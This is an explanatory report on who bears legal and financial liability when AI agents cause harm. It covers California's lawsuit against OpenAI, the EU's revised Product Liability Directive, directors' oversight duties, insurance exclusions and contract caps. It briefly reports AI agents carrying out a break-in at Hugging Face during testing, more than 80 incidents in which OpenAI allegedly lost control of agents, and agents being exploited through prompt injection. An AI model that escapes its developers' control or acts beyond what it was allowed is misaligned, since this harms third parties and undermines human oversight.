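Some later US rulings concern the companies that supply the AI. In July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California let a job applicant argue that Workday, which sells software for screening applicants, was legally an agent of the employers using it. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot after her son's death. Both were early rulings on whether claims could proceed. Neither found the company liable or decided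 who bears the loss when an AI agent makes an unexpected payment.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state claims the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). If California proves this, OpenAI cannot rely on the responsibility gap, even if nobody could have predicted each step its agents took.

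According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments inadequately and misled the public about safety. The state's complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has ruled on these allegations.

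*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards.

Following common practice is not always a good defence. In a 1932 negligence case, *The T.J. Hooper*, a US court held tugboat owners liable because their tugs lacked working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few owners supplied them. Learned Hand, the judge who devised the formula, wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. California's claims rest on unfair competition and public nuisance, not negligence, so the case is only an analogy.

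The state wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, and it wants any profits from the alleged violations returned. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted every misled customer separately, the penalty could be far larger. The orders may matter more than the penalty, because they could impose safeguards before another incident.

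Florida had already sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state relies on both negligence and strict liability, among other grounds, so it could still win even if it fails to show that OpenAI did not take reasonable care. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable for alleged "reckless and willful conduct".

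### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, explicitly including software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December, a date the EU corrected in May. Older products stay under the old rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones.

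A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer can be a company that develops the product, including for its own use, or one that sells it under its own name. A retailer that built its own refund agent and used it in the EU might therefore count as a manufacturer. The model's vendor could also be liable if the model was a defective component, and the injured person could claim the full amount from either company.

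The directive compensates people only for death, injury, and damage to property or data, along with the losses that follow from them:

| What happens | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Faulty software in a smart kettle burns a customer | Yes |
| An agent destroys family photos that a customer stored with a shop's printing service | Yes, if a defect in the software caused the loss |
| An agent wrongly refuses a £40 refund | No, because the customer has lost only money |
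| An agent deletes a company's sales records | No, because the data are professional and the victim is a company |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes the same limit on claims for lost money, and reports that JPMorgan leaves the client to bear losses from its AI agent. A victim of a bad payment would need another legal claim, such as breach of contract.

For losses that the directive covers, a company's lack of control over an AI system is a weak defence. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if it refuses. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the victim shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce liability, so a manufacturer would owe a victim just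 as much if an attacker had exploited a defect through prompt injection.

Software makers also remain responsible after the sale. A company cannot escape liability by showing that a defect arose later if the defect came from an update the manufacturer controlled or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A court may also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

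However, the directive gives a company a defence against liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Proving that the company itself didn't know is not enough. If the product stays under the manufacturer's control, the relevant knowledge includes what scientists learn during that period. This defence is therefore hard to use for a known weakness such as prompt injection, but it could leave the first victim of a completely new failure without compensation.

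Countries may exclude this defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products. The same defect could therefore lead to compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

Many countries were late in adopting the directive. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that three of the 27 member states had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had drafts, seven had taken initial steps and five had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany published the law on 27 October, but that Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December.

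Victims generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so until their country passes a law to implement it, they may have to rely on the old rules. National judges must still interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as they can.

The EU also planned an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents have led to new calls for such a law, including for harm that AI causes during testing. The Hugging Face break-in shows the gap, since the victim was a company and the agents were still being tested. EU lawmakers are split over whether to bring the rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

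### Directors' duty of oversight

Directors can also face claims from shareholders. Many large US companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, where the *Caremark* case (1996) established that directors have a duty to oversee the company. Under *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors breach this duty if they utterly fail to set up a system for reporting problems, or set one up and then consciously ignore it.

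Shareholders seldom win such cases, because they have to show bad faith and not just poor judgement. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a case proceed over Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board allegedly had no committee or regular process for hearing about food safety, the company's most important risk. In 2022, a Delaware court dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers. The board's oversight of cybersecurity may have been poor, but the shareholders had not shown bad faith.

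The duty would probably matter most to a company whose main business depends on AI. Directors of an AI developer would be in a weak legal position if they had no way of hearing about serious safety incidents, or if they heard about repeated lawbreaking and did nothing. Directors of a retailer that uses an AI agent to handle refunds face less legal risk, but they could not safely ignore the problem if they knew the agent was illegally refusing thousands of refunds. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that senior executives also have a duty of oversight.

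Directors who pay attention and keep records are better placed to meet this duty, whatever the outcome. The duty does not require them to guarantee that an AI system will work as intended. It does little for victims, because shareholders usually bring these claims on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the European Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, explains that model providers must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking serious risks, and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A board that did this would have useful evidence against a claim that it had no system at all.

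### What insurers will and won't cover

Insurance spreads one company's loss across a group of companies that pay premiums. It works best when their losses are independent. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a £100,000 claim. It can expect to pay about £10 million a year, and between £8 million and £12 million in most years. If all the customers use the same model and any failure hits all of them at once, the average is still £10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £1 billion in the other.

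Some insurers have started to exclude AI. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liability. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. W. R. Berkley's proposed exclusion, for policies such as directors' and professional liability, would apply to almost any use of AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for many American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies.

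An optional exclusion applies only if an insurer adds it to a policy, so the retailer has to read its own policy at every renewal. It should also check what kind of loss the policy covers. Liability insurance pays for claims by other people, so even a policy without an AI exclusion would probably not cover £50,000 that the refund agent paid to fraudsters. The retailer might need crime or cyber insurance for that, and those policies have their own exclusions.

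Organisations can also buy specialist cover. The German insurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI that performs worse than expected. If the retailer's agent was right 99.5% of the time when the policy began and its accuracy later fell to 95%, such a policy might pay for the resulting losses. It might not pay for an expensive mistake by an agent that was still right 99.5% of the time.

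Insurers can also make customers safer by charging less to those that have a daily cap or a tested stop. But insurance can give a company less reason to take care, which is partly why insurers make customers pay the first part of each loss.

### What a contract can move

The retailer could try to recover its losses from the vendor. It would first have to show that the vendor had broken the contract, which is difficult when the vendor never promised correct outputs. Software contracts also commonly limit the vendor's total liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and often exclude lost profits. Under such a limit, a retailer that had paid £12,000 in fees and lost £50,000 in a day could recover at most £12,000.

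A higher cap is worth more for some losses than for others. The retailer might accept the ordinary cap for wrong refunds but ask for a separate, higher one for leaks of customers' data by the vendor. The vendor will probably want a higher price in return, and may refuse a small customer.

These limits bind only the companies that agree to them. Under the EU directive, a company cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. Under English law, a business similarly cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. The retailer and its vendor can agree on which of them finally pays, but the customer can still claim from the retailer if the retailer is liable.

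### What nobody can transfer

Insurance and contracts change who pays for harm, but the victim still suffers it. No payout makes a customer safe again once a violent former partner has their address, and even a full payment may arrive after years of argument.

The retailer also cannot transfer the loss of its customers' trust. A customer whose refund the agent wrongly refused dealt with the retailer and may never have heard of the vendor. If the refusals drive away 100 customers who each bring in £60 of profit a year, the retailer loses £6,000 a year, and others may leave after hearing about it. An insurer might cover some of that loss, but the retailer still has to contact the people it refused, explain what happened and pay them what it owes.
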